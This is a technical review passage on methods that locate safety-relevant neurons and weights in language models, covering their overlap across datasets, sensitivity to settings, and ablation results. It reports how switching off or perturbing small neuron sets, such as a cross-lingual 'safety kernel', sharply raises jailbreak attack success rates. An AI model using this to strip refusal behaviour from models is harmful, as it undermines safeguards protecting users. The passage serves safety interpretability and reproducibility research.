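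| Method | Prompts per dataset | Models | Ten-way IoU | Ten-way IoU after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | Chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | Same as SNIP | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | Chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | Pretrained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

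The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover four models and several thresholds, while the other two ranges cover only different models. For SNIP and Wanda, the researchers also drew the AdvBench sample five times, and the standard deviation of the IoU across those samples was at most 0.01 on the two Llama 2 models.

Zongmin Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate in most settings and conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism.

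The lowest figure, 0.01, is for NLSR on Mistral. NLSR reached 0.39 on Llama 3 and 0.45 on Qwen. Part of the trouble may be that NLSR selects entries of the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, and only their product affects the model. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A)=BA$$

so two updates can change the model in exactly the same way and have very different entries. A low overlap between entries is therefore weak evidence that safety depends on different parts of the model. This doesn't explain why the overlap was so much lower on Mistral than on the other two models.

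### What the ten regions agreed on

Subtracting the utility region lowered the IoU for every method. For the top 1 per cent of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, subtracting the top 2 per cent of utility weights lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18.

The size of the fall puts a limit on how much of the agreement was about safety. Subtraction takes the same components out of all ten regions. If the IoU is $I$ before and $J$ after, then the share of the common components (those in all ten regions) that also belonged to the utility region is at least

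$$\frac{I-J}{I(1-J)}$$

Removing the utility region's neurons lowered the IoU of SafeNeuron's ten regions on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose the ten regions originally contained 100 different neurons, 62 of which were in every region. Removing 55 of those 62 would leave 7 common neurons out of 45, an IoU of 0.16. Removing fewer of the common neurons would have left a higher IoU, regardless of which other neurons were removed.

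By this calculation, which Zongmin Li and colleagues do not make, at least 82 to 88 per cent of the neurons that SafeNeuron identified with every dataset were also utility neurons, depending on the model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, when the safety and utility regions each contain the top 1 per cent of weights, the minimum is about 66 per cent for Wanda and 39 per cent for SNIP. SafeNeuron's overlap of around 0.6 therefore consists mostly of neurons that also matter for ordinary text.

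*Who Transfers Safety?* supports this with a similar removal score, applied only to attention neurons. It selected the top 3 per cent of neurons in each layer twice, once on jailbreak prompts and once on harmless ones. Across three models and seven languages, 91 to 95 per cent of the neurons selected on harmless prompts were also selected on jailbreak prompts.

When two rankings are this similar, subtraction can also make a region less stable. A neuron far above the cutoff on harmful prompts is usually above it on harmless prompts too, so subtraction removes it. The neurons that remain tend to be close to the cutoff, where a small change in score can add or remove them. Some of the low overlap after subtraction may therefore be noise.

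### How low a ten-way IoU of 0.29 is

An IoU of 0.29 seems to suggest that the regions are mostly different, but this depends on how many regions there are. As an illustration, suppose that all regions are the same size, that a share $c$ of each is a core common to all of them, and that no component outside the core is in more than one region. For $n$ regions,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_n=\frac{c}{c+n(1-c)}$$

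The IoU is $c/(2-c)$ for two regions and $c/(10-9c)$ for ten, where $c$ is the fraction of each region's components that are in the core and the rest appear in no other region. If each region has 100 components and 80 are in the core, two regions contain 120 different components and have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. Ten regions contain 280 and have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29.

| Share of each region in the core | IoU of two regions | IoU of ten regions |
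|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

SNIP's lowest figures are thus compatible with a wide range of agreement. If the ten regions are equal in size, a ten-way IoU of 0.29 means that between about 31 and 80 per cent of each region's weights are common to all ten.

The ten-way IoU also doesn't determine the average pairwise IoU, which has to be measured directly. A ten-way IoU of 0.29 would go with an average pairwise IoU of about 0.50 if each weight outside the core were in three of the ten regions, and about 0.86 if each were in nine.

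#### Comparison with chance

Two random selections that each contain a share $q$ of the components have an expected IoU of about $q/(2-q)$. When each selection contains 20 per cent of the components, the size NLSR uses, the expected IoU is 0.11 for two random selections and about one in ten million for ten.

Nearly all the published figures are therefore far above chance. NLSR on Mistral may be an exception, because its ten-way IoU of 0.01 could arise if only about 5 per cent of each region were common to all ten and the rest were random.

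Random selection is also a weak baseline. Wanda tends to select large weights whatever text it runs on, so its regions would overlap well above chance even if they had nothing to do with safety. A stronger baseline would be the overlap between a region found with harmful prompts and one found with harmless prompts.

### Adding the datasets in a different order

Zongmin Li and colleagues also checked whether the overlap stabilises as they added more datasets. They did this for several methods and describe one case in detail, SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after subtraction. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one by one, the last sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3 per cent, so the curve appeared to level off. When they added the original dataset last instead, it lowered the IoU by 23.7 per cent.

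Both sequences end with the same ten datasets and the same IoU, 0.19. The curve levelled off in the first sequence because the later datasets were so alike. The nine samples came from one collection and had almost identical average meanings, while the original dataset came from elsewhere and differed slightly. A flat curve is good evidence of convergence only if the datasets added at the end differ from the earlier ones.

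The size of the last drop also gives the overlap of the nine samples without the original dataset, which is 0.19 divided by 0.763, or about 0.25. The regions therefore had little joint overlap even when all nine samples came from a single collection. The difference between the two sources lowered the overlap further but was not the main reason it was low.

The illustration is too simple to match these results. Pairs that included the original dataset had an IoU at least 0.10 below that of any other pair, whereas the illustration predicts the same IoU for every pair. With a ten-way IoU of 0.19, it also predicts that the last dataset will lower the IoU by about 8 per cent, whichever dataset that is. A sample from the same collection lowered it by less, probably because many neurons outside the common core were in several of the nine regions. The core of 80 per cent is therefore best read as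 an upper limit for SNIP's lowest figures, not as an estimate.

### Whether similar prompts give similar regions

To study how the prompts' subject influences the results, Zongmin Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one category of harm. They used five datasets for SNIP and Wanda, on cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. For SafeNeuron they used twelve, on categories such as copyright, privacy and economic crime. They left out NLSR because they could not find enough prompts.

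The paper used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to measure how close two datasets were in meaning. It averaged the vectors of all the prompts in each dataset and took the cosine similarity between the two averages. It then calculated the correlation between this similarity and the IoU of the corresponding regions. A correlation of 1 would mean that IoU rises with similarity in an exact straight line, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

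| Method | Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda | Both Llama 2 models | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Across the models tested, SafeNeuron's correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. Similarity in meaning therefore accounts for up to 59 per cent of the variation in Wanda's overlap, but at most 8 per cent of the variation in SafeNeuron's.

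The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is weaker than these correlations suggest. Five datasets make only ten pairs, and each dataset is in four of them, so one unusual dataset could produce much of the pattern. Ordinary p-values are calculated as if the pairs were independent, so they tend to overstate the certainty. For SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 model, the correlation isn't statistically significant even when the pairs are treated as independent.

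If the correlation is real, it has two possible explanations. SNIP and Wanda may select weights that process the topic of a request, such as drugs, and have little to do with refusing it. Or the model may use partly different weights to refuse different kinds of request, as Liu and colleagues' test with suicide prompts suggested for neurons. The second explanation would be more plausible if ablating the weights found with drug prompts made the model refuse fewer requests about drugs but didn't affect its answers to innocent questions about medicines.

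Zongmin Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may rely more on patterns internal to the model than on the meaning of the prompts. But the regions it identified changed when the prompts came from a different collection, even though their average meaning differed only slightly. Collections differ in prompt length and wording, which may affect SafeNeuron's results more than topic does. Running the method on paraphrases of the same prompts would test this.

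### A method with 90 per cent overlap

Behrouzi and colleagues reported a much higher overlap for *NeST*, which selects neurons using a linear probe. When they ran it with two collections of harmful prompts, the two sets of selected neurons had an average IoU of 0.902 across ten text models, ranging from 0.839 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.949 in Llama-3.2-3B. They took this as a sign that the neurons are associated with recognising and refusing harm in general, not with one dataset.

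The IoU of 0.902 comes from comparing only two datasets. In the illustration with a common core, a pairwise IoU of 0.902 corresponds to a core of about 95 per cent and a ten-way IoU of about 0.65, which is within the range for Wanda before subtraction. The number of datasets alone could therefore explain why one method appears very stable and the other only moderately stable.

The test was also easier because Behrouzi and colleagues used the same harmless prompts in both runs. The probe is trained on harmful and harmless prompts together, so about half of its training data was identical.

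They also retrained the probe on the same prompts, changing only the random seed. The average IoU was 0.768, and it was as low as 0.633 in Qwen2.5-7B. In nine of the ten models, a new seed changed the selection more than a new harmful dataset did. The comparison between datasets must therefore have used a fixed seed, because otherwise it would have shown nearly all of this variation too. With a new seed for each dataset, the overlap would probably have been well below 0.9.

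Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the effect of the seed to neurons near the selection threshold and to redundant neurons, which the probe can swap for one another without losing accuracy. This is plausible, and it would mean that the probe's main selections are more stable than 0.768 suggests. Comparing *NeST* fairly with the other methods would require running them all on the same ten datasets and reporting both pairwise and ten-way figures.

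### Overlap across languages

Zongmin Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their conclusion. They tested four methods on a few models of moderate size, using public datasets that were mostly in English. They studied only which weights a method selects, not activations. They also describe IoU as a fairly narrow measure of consistency and leave for future work how overlap relates to a region's effect on safety. Some research on several languages has begun to address that question by measuring both the overlap and the effect of ablating the shared part.

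Translating the prompts is a demanding test of a method. A translated prompt keeps its meaning but shares few tokens with the original, so the method will usually no longer pick out a neuron that responds to particular English words. Yiran Zhao and colleagues usually found an overlap of less than 30 per cent between languages. They divided the number of shared neurons by the size of one language's region, so this figure is not an IoU. For two regions of equal size, 30 per cent corresponds to an IoU of about 0.18. They did not test what the shared neurons do by switching them off.

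*Who Transfers Safety?* ran that test. For each of several languages, the researchers selected the attention neurons in both that language's safety region and the English one. These shared neurons differed from language to language. Masking them raised the attack success rate in the non-English languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while masking random neurons raised it by less than 1.5 points. Masking each language's whole region raised the average rate by 26 to 37 points. The effect of the shared neurons was about a sixth to a third as large, although the paper calls the two effects comparable. Both the shared neurons and many of those not shared with English have a causal role in refusal.

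Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, compared regions across ten languages in models that also process images. They found moderate overlap, which they interpret as a partly shared safety structure.

#### A small shared set with a large effect

The clearest evidence that regions can overlap little and still have an important part in common comes from Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*. They searched for safety neurons separately in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. A neuron here is one output of an MLP matrix. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s average activation on harmful and harmless prompts, and $\rho_i$ is the typical spread of its activation within each group, its score is

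$$\mathrm{SCAR}_i=z\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\rho_i}\right)+z(\Delta_i)$$

where $z$ converts each value to the number of standard deviations above the average for that matrix. The first term favours neurons that separate the two groups cleanly, and the second favours neurons with a large difference in activation. Xie and colleagues took the top 5,000 neurons in each language and called the neurons common to all six lists the *safety kernel*.

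They then switched off different sets of neurons and measured the attack success rate (ASR) in the six languages, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen3-8B: share of neurons (%) | Qwen3-8B: average ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: share of neurons (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.4 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Random, same number per matrix as the kernel | 0.12 | 17.6 | 0.15 | 24.2 |
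| Shared kernel | 0.12 | 69.1 | 0.15 | 71.6 |
| Each language's own region | 0.57 | 76.8 | 0.55 | 76.4 |

The kernel contained 21 per cent of the neurons in a single language's region in Qwen and 27 per cent in Llama, but switching it off had about 90 per cent of the effect of switching off the whole region. All six regions together contained 1.35 per cent of the neurons in Qwen and 0.92 per cent in Llama, so the six-way IoU was about 0.09 in Qwen and 0.16 in Llama. This is lower than most of the ten-way figures for SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron. Someone who measured only the overlap might have concluded that the six languages had no common safety mechanism.

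These figures also provide a second check on the illustration. If the languages had shared no neurons outside the kernel, the six regions together would have contained about 2.8 per cent of the neurons in Qwen and 2.6 per cent in Llama. They contained half of that or less, so some of the languages, but not all six, must have shared many neurons.

The kernel did not depend much on any one language. When Xie and colleagues left out one language at a time, the set common to the other five was 8.3 per cent larger on average. The increase ranged from 4 per cent without Italian to 17.6 per cent without Bengali.

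The kernel accounted for a much larger share of the total effect than the shared attention neurons did in *Who Transfers Safety?*. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier study examined attention, the later one examined MLPs, and they scored neurons differently. The teams behind these two studies and the vision-language study overlap, so independent replication would be useful.

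The ablation test also lacks an important control. A neuron on all six lists probably scores very high on most of them, so switching off the kernel may have a large effect because it contains the highest-scoring neurons, whether or not the languages share them. Switching off the same number of top-scoring neurons from one language's list and testing all six languages would show how much the sharing matters.

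## How thresholds and other settings change the result

A method can return different regions for the same model and dataset, depending on how many components the user selects, how they combine the prompts, which words they treat as refusal, and what they count as a harmful reply. Some of these choices change the result more than using new prompts does.

### The share of components selected

For SNIP and Wanda, the main setting is $q$, the percentage of weights with the highest safety scores that go into the region. Zongmin Li and colleagues tried seven values on Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured the overlap of the ten regions each time:

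| $q$ (%) | Ten-way IoU, SNIP | Ten-way IoU, Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The 13B model showed the same pattern. Chance overlap is still negligible when the region covers 9 per cent of the weights, so overlap more likely rises because a larger region has a smaller share of its weights close to the cutoff, where a slight change in score can push them out. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 24 per cent of the weights in the top 1 per cent would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the cutoff, compared with 17 per cent of those in the top 9 per cent.

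Changing $q$ can reverse a comparison between methods. SafeNeuron's IoU on this model was 0.62, so Wanda looks less stable than SafeNeuron at $q=1$ and more stable at $q=9$.

Raising the utility threshold $p$, the percentage of top utility weights to subtract, has the opposite effect. With $q$ at 3 per cent, raising $p$ from 3 to 7 per cent lowered the IoU from 0.22 to 0.19 for SNIP and from 0.33 to 0.28 for Wanda. Raising $p$ and $q$ together, from 1 to 6 per cent, increased the IoU from 0.20 to 0.24 for SNIP and from 0.31 to 0.35 for Wanda. The IoU reported for SNIP after subtraction could therefore range from 0.17 to 0.24 on this one model, depending on the two thresholds.

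#### Ablation and activation tests

The number of components switched off also affects the results of causal tests, often far from proportionally. When Yiran Zhao and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of safety neurons, the attack success rate jumped at 0.1 per cent of all neurons in Mistral, 0.15 per cent in Llama 3 and 0.3 per cent in Llama 2. If they had stopped at 0.1 per cent in Llama 2, they might have concluded that the neurons were unnecessary. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues found that switching off their top 10 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 1.8 per cent on 200 HarmBench prompts. Switching off the top 20 reduced it by 39.7 per cent, and switching off the top 200 reduced it by 71.3 per cent.

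When Wei Zhao and colleagues held TripWire's neurons at their harmful averages, they tried two sizes of selection:

| Model | Neurons held | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,001 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.70 |
| | 2,503 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 4.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 5.22 |
| | 2,500 | 0.3 | 31.3 | 4.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 7.02 |
| | 2,502 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 5.87 |

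In Llama-3.1-8B, the larger set lowered the ASR by less than one percentage point but more than tripled over-refusal. Reporting only the ASR would make the larger set look better, though most users would probably prefer the smaller one.

### A cutoff in the paper and a count in the code

Yiran Zhao and colleagues define safety neurons by a cutoff, $\epsilon$, but Zongmin Li and colleagues report that the released code uses a fixed count of 1,000 or 2,000 neurons per matrix.

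A score cutoff and a fixed count per matrix can select different neurons from the same scores. Suppose the neurons in one matrix score 9, 7, 5 and 1, and those in another score 3, 2, 1 and 1. A cutoff of 4 selects three neurons from the first matrix and none from the second, while a count of two selects two from each. A fixed count selects neurons from every matrix, even if they have little effect.

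The cutoff is also more sensitive to prompt length than a count is. The score covers all the tokens in a prompt, so longer prompts tend to produce higher scores. Because a neuron must reach the cutoff on every prompt, one very short prompt could exclude many neurons. A count largely avoids this because it depends only on how neurons rank within the same prompt.

A fixed count is a different share of each matrix. The table treats every output of the query, key, value and up matrices as a neuron, and every input of the down matrix:

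| Matrix | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,000 of 4,096 (24%) | 1,000 of 4,096 (24%) | 1,000 of 3,584 (28%) |
| Key and value, each | 1,000 of 4,096 (24%) | 1,000 of 1,024 (98%) | All 512 |
| Up and down, each | 2,000 of 11,008 (18%) | 2,000 of 14,336 (14%) | 2,000 of 18,944 (11%) |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have small key and value matrices because several attention heads share the same keys and values. With this way of counting, the rule would exclude almost no key or value neurons in Llama 3 and none in Qwen. Those neurons would then appear in the region whatever the prompts were about, which would raise the IoU for reasons unrelated to safety.

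The original experiments probably did not work like this, because a rule that lets through 98 per cent of key and value neurons on each prompt would probably leave many more than the 2,329 neurons in the region reported for Llama 3. The code may count a matrix's inputs instead of its outputs, in which case 1,000 would be 24 per cent of a key matrix in Llama 3. Defining a neuron as "a row or column" is therefore too vague for someone who wants to repeat the experiment.

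### The number of prompts

Under a rule that a neuron must be active on every prompt, each extra prompt makes the rule stricter. If a neuron is active on a share $r$ of all prompts, and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing $n$ of them is

$$P(\text{selected})=r^{n}$$

| Share of prompts on which the neuron is active | Chance of passing 10 prompts | 200 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
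| 99% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With 10 prompts, a neuron has an even chance of selection if it is active on about 93 per cent of prompts. With 200 prompts, it must be active on about 99.7 per cent to have the same chance. Two papers that state the same rule can therefore apply quite different standards.

In Llama 3, the region shrank rapidly at first but lost only 15 of its 2,329 neurons when the number of documents rose from 200 to 800. If each of the 2,329 had been active on 99.9 per cent of documents, about 45 per cent of them would have dropped out. So the neurons that remained must have been active on practically every document. They may always respond to harm, or they may respond to all text. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that most of the neurons SafeNeuron selects with every dataset are also utility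 neurons.

Real prompts aren't independent, especially when they come from one collection. As with the overlap curves, the region may stabilize only because the new prompts resemble the old ones.

Requiring a neuron to be active on at least 95 per cent of prompts, rather than all of them, would mostly remove this dependence on the number of prompts. A neuron active on 99 per cent of prompts would almost certainly pass with either 200 or 800 prompts. One strange or mislabelled prompt would also have little effect. Methods that average over prompts and select a fixed share of components have neither problem, since extra prompts make their scores more precise without shrinking the region.

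### The words that stand for refusal

Liu and colleagues tested how much perturbation probing depends on its lists of refusal and compliance tokens by changing the lists and counting how many of the original 50 neurons remained. Narrowing the compliance list from five tokens to two kept 78 to 86 per cent of them. Broadening the refusal list from one token to three kept 54 per cent, and replacing the refusal token with a different one kept 30 per cent.

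The order of these results follows from how the method computes its direction $d_F$ from the average vectors of the two lists. A single refusal word supplies the whole of its list's average, whereas each of five compliance words supplies only a fifth of theirs. As a simplified example, suppose that all the word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions can then be calculated for each change:

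| Change to the word lists | Neurons kept, of 50 | Cosine similarity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Five compliance words reduced to two | 39–43 | 0.89 |
| One refusal word increased to three | 27 | 0.67 |
| A different refusal word | 15 | 0.17 |

Real refusal words have related vectors, so the true similarities are probably higher, but the ranking is the same. For comparison, the lists from two random halves of the prompts shared 47 of 50 neurons. In this experiment, the choice of refusal word mattered far more than the choice of prompts.

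How the prompts are altered also matters. Liu and colleagues tried scrambling the letters of alarming words, removing those words, and using a matched prompt on the same topic. The lists from any two of these methods shared 31 to 36 neurons.

The token position in the reply had the largest effect of any setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ran the method separately for each of the first four tokens of a refusal, and the resulting lists shared only 1 to 5 of their 50 neurons. Switching off the neurons in one of the lists made the model comply with 14 of 16 prompts. Switching off any of the other three lists had no such effect, and switching off all four together produced compliance on only one prompt. If the researchers had examined only the first token, they would have concluded that these MLP neurons hardly mattered in this model.

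#### Averages or maximums

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the logits of several words. Suppose three refusal words have logits of 10, 2 and 2, and three compliance words each have a logit of 8. The highest refusal logit is 2 above the highest compliance logit, which predicts a refusal, but the average refusal logit is about 3.3 below the average compliance logit, which predicts compliance.

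Eswar and colleagues define their refusal measure with maximums in the main text but with averages in the algorithm, so a reader can't tell which produced the results. The choice between maximums and averages may explain why Liu and colleagues got different results from two tests on the same 16 prompts. Switching off 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 64 per cent in one test and by 49 per cent in the other, which used maximums.

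### Refusal format and harmful content

The result depends heavily on the outcome measure. One example is the set of 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, which mainly control how the model phrases its refusals. The intact model usually began by saying that it was unable to assist. When Liu and colleagues switched the neurons off, the model instead responded to 296 of 520 harmful prompts by warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 96 replies were unclear, such as the opening of a short story or an article, and 3 gave harmful help with disclaimers.

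The ASR for these replies depends almost entirely on the judge:

| Judge | Replies counted as successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list of first-person refusals | 296 + 96 + 3 | 76% |
| The same list plus "illegal" and "unethical" | 96 | 18% |
| Judge of harmful content | 3 | 0.6% |

The first two rows are estimates that assume every warning contains one of the added words and no unclear reply contains a listed phrase. Under the first judge, 50 neurons would have appeared responsible for most of the model's safety. Under the second, the effect would have appeared much smaller. The second judge would also have missed the only three harmful replies, because their disclaimers mention illegality.

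Even the content judge's figure is somewhat uncertain. Some of the unclear replies started to produce the requested text before changing course, and a stricter judge might count some of them as harmful. If all 96 counted, the ASR would be 19 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the prompts they had used to find the neurons. The model originally refused 14 of those prompts, but complied with 12 of them (86 per cent) with the same number of neurons switched off. The prompts were different, but the gap between 86 and 0.6 per cent is so large that it probably reflects a looser definition of compliance in the smaller test. Replies in that test stopped after 60 tokens, and a rule based only on whether the model refused would count a bare warning as compliance.

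Yiran Zhao and colleagues also relied on keywords, so some of the replies they counted as successful attacks may have been warnings without an apology. The models' mathematics scores suggest that the replies were probably not gibberish, but the models could still have changed how they phrase refusals. Running a content judge on the saved replies would show whether this happened.

Keyword lists also transfer poorly between models. Zongmin Li and colleagues searched Llama 2's responses for only "I cannot" and "can't". The results closely matched a human's judgments, but the same list would miss Qwen3-4B's usual "I'm unable to assist" and make the intact model look unsafe.

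The reverse mistake is possible when a method adds refusals instead of removing them. Eswar and colleagues selected rows using the opening words of refusals, then scored the replies with a classifier sensitive to the same wording. They acknowledge that a model that had learned only to open its replies like refusals would pass both tests. They consider this unlikely because the edited models also refused more requests in harm categories not used in the selection.

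### Choosing the best of 36 settings

Researchers often try many settings and report the one that worked best. Eswar and colleagues describe their search clearly, so it's possible to work out how much it could have affected their results. The share of rows they set to zero to make a model refuse is $k$, and a second setting, $\lambda$, protects rows that matter for ordinary language:

$$S_i=C_i-\lambda\,r_i$$

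$C_i$ is higher when row $i$ promotes compliance more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and $r_i$ is the row's rank by importance for ordinary text. The method zeroes the rows with the highest $S_i$.

The researchers tried six values for each of two settings, giving 36 combinations for each model, scoring method and category of harm. A combination was acceptable if the model refused no more than 10 per cent of matched harmless prompts and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed at or below 100. From the acceptable combinations, they reported the one with the highest refusal rate on 500 harmful test prompts. They therefore used the same prompts to choose the settings and to measure how well those settings worked.

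Random variation alone can make the best of many settings look better than it is. If all 36 combinations had a true refusal rate of 80 per cent, each measured rate would typically be off by about 1.8 percentage points, and the highest of 36 independent measurements would average about 84 per cent. The real combinations share their prompts and many of their rows, so their errors tend to be correlated and the overestimate should be smaller.

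The larger problem is that the reported figure is the best case. For hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 49 per cent before the edit. The six combinations of settings that Eswar and colleagues list raised it to between 61 and 81 per cent. The reported gain is about 33 points, but another reasonable choice of settings would have given 12.

A search also tends to select settings near the limits the researchers impose. For medical prompts in the smallest Llama model, the standard values of $k$ produced no acceptable result, so the researchers added larger and intermediate ones. One of the chosen settings had a perplexity of 99, just under the limit of 100 and about four times the original 25. In another case, no combination met the 10 per cent limit on refusals of harmless prompts, so they raised it to 20 per cent. The limit also covered only one kind of harmless prompt. On another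 kind, written to sound harmful, over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent.

The search probably doesn't explain the main result. On hate and crime prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient-based and related scores reached refusal rates of 82 to 95 per cent, while random rows reached at most 38 per cent in any category. Random selection was also searched, but only over $k$. The researchers tested the stricter layer-matched control only at the setting that had worked best for the real selection. That control averaged 27 per cent refusal on hate prompts, against 81 per cent for the real rows, a difference far too large to come from picking the best of 36 settings.

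On medical prompts in Qwen3-8B, the two main scoring methods reached 66.6 and 66.2 per cent. This difference is too small to rank them, because sampling error alone can be as large as 4.4 points with 500 prompts. A fairer comparison would use one set of prompts to choose every method's settings and another to measure the results, and would give the controls the same number of attempts.

### What a paper should report

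The attempt to repeat the second stage of the safety-layer method ran into trouble partly because the published code left out the refusal judge. To let others repeat a search for safety-relevant components, a paper should give:

- the exact unit, including whether it is an input or an output of each matrix, and how many candidates each matrix contains;
- the selection rule as the code applies it, including whether it uses a cutoff or a count, whether it ranks components within a row, a matrix or the whole model, and how it combines prompts;
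- the harmful and harmless prompts, the utility threshold, the chat template and the token position at which the method reads activations;
- the refusal and compliance words, if the method uses any, and whether it takes their average or their maximum;
- the full judge, including its keyword list or instructions, together with the length limit and sampling settings for the replies;
- every setting the researchers tried, the results for each, and the prompts they used to choose between them.

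Publishing the list of selected components and the model's saved replies would help even more. Other researchers could then measure overlap directly, or apply a different judge, without first reproducing every setting.

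## Methods compared side by side

Results from separate papers can't show which method works best, because the tests differ too much. Yiran Zhao and colleagues used a method called SafeNeuron to choose about 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they switched those neurons off, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 19 to 83 per cent. Qi and colleagues used the same method to choose 0.5 per cent of that model's weights and added noise to them, and the ASR rose only from 15 to 27 per cent. Qi and colleagues also used different prompts and a stricter judge, and adding noise to a neuron affects it differently from switching it off.

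A few studies have compared several methods on the same test. Some found clear winners, but the test often favours one way of scoring.

### Noise in the highest-scoring weights

Qi and colleagues compared their own score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), with SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and GMT (Gradient-Mask Tuning). GMT is a method for choosing which weights to train, and it ranks them by the size of the loss gradient alone. Every method used prompts from AdvBench. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the top 0.1 to 5 per cent of weights on each list and measured the ASR on 400 HarmBench prompts and on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The HarmBench results with noise in 1 per cent of the weights were:

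| Model | No noise | Random | SafeNeuron | GMT | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (pretrained) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
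| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.5 | 20.1 | 24.4 | 26.5 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

Adding noise to the weights ranked highest by ESI gave the highest attack success rate (ASR) in every model, at every share of weights and on both test sets. In three of the eight models, noise in the top 0.1 per cent of weights by ESI raised the ASR on HarmBench more than noise in the top 5 per cent by any other method.

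Much of this test was fair. The scoring prompts and the test prompts came from different collections, and the judge, GPT-4o, was a different model from the one ESI uses to compute its gradients. GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance with the harmful request, counted as a success. Gibberish would not have counted, so the models must still have been able to write coherent harmful replies despite the noise.

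#### The scale of the noise

Each score contains a guess about how far a weight will move, so the scale of the noise can favour one of them. If weight $i$ receives noise with standard deviation $s_i$, the resulting change in safety $S$ has, to a first approximation, a standard deviation of

$$\mathrm{SD}(\Delta S)\approx\sqrt{\sum_i\left(s_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2}$$

where the sum covers the selected weights. If $s_i$ is proportional to $\sigma(\theta_i)$, the spread that ESI uses, each term is proportional to a squared ESI score. The top weights by ESI then give the largest possible value for a selection of that size, so ESI would have a built-in advantage. Noise of the same size for every weight would instead favour the plain gradient, and noise in proportion to each weight would favour a score like SNIP's.

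For example, suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.4 and belongs to a matrix with a spread of 0.01, while another has a gradient of 0.3 and belongs to a matrix with a spread of 0.02. If both weights receive noise of 0.01, their effects are 0.004 and 0.003, so the first matters more. If each weight instead receives noise equal to its matrix's spread, the effects are 0.004 and 0.006, so the second matters more.

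Qi and colleagues say the disturbance was Gaussian noise but don't give its scale. If they used the same scale for every weight, the test favoured GMT, which would make ESI's lead more impressive. If they scaled the noise by $\sigma$, some of ESI's lead came from the design of the test.

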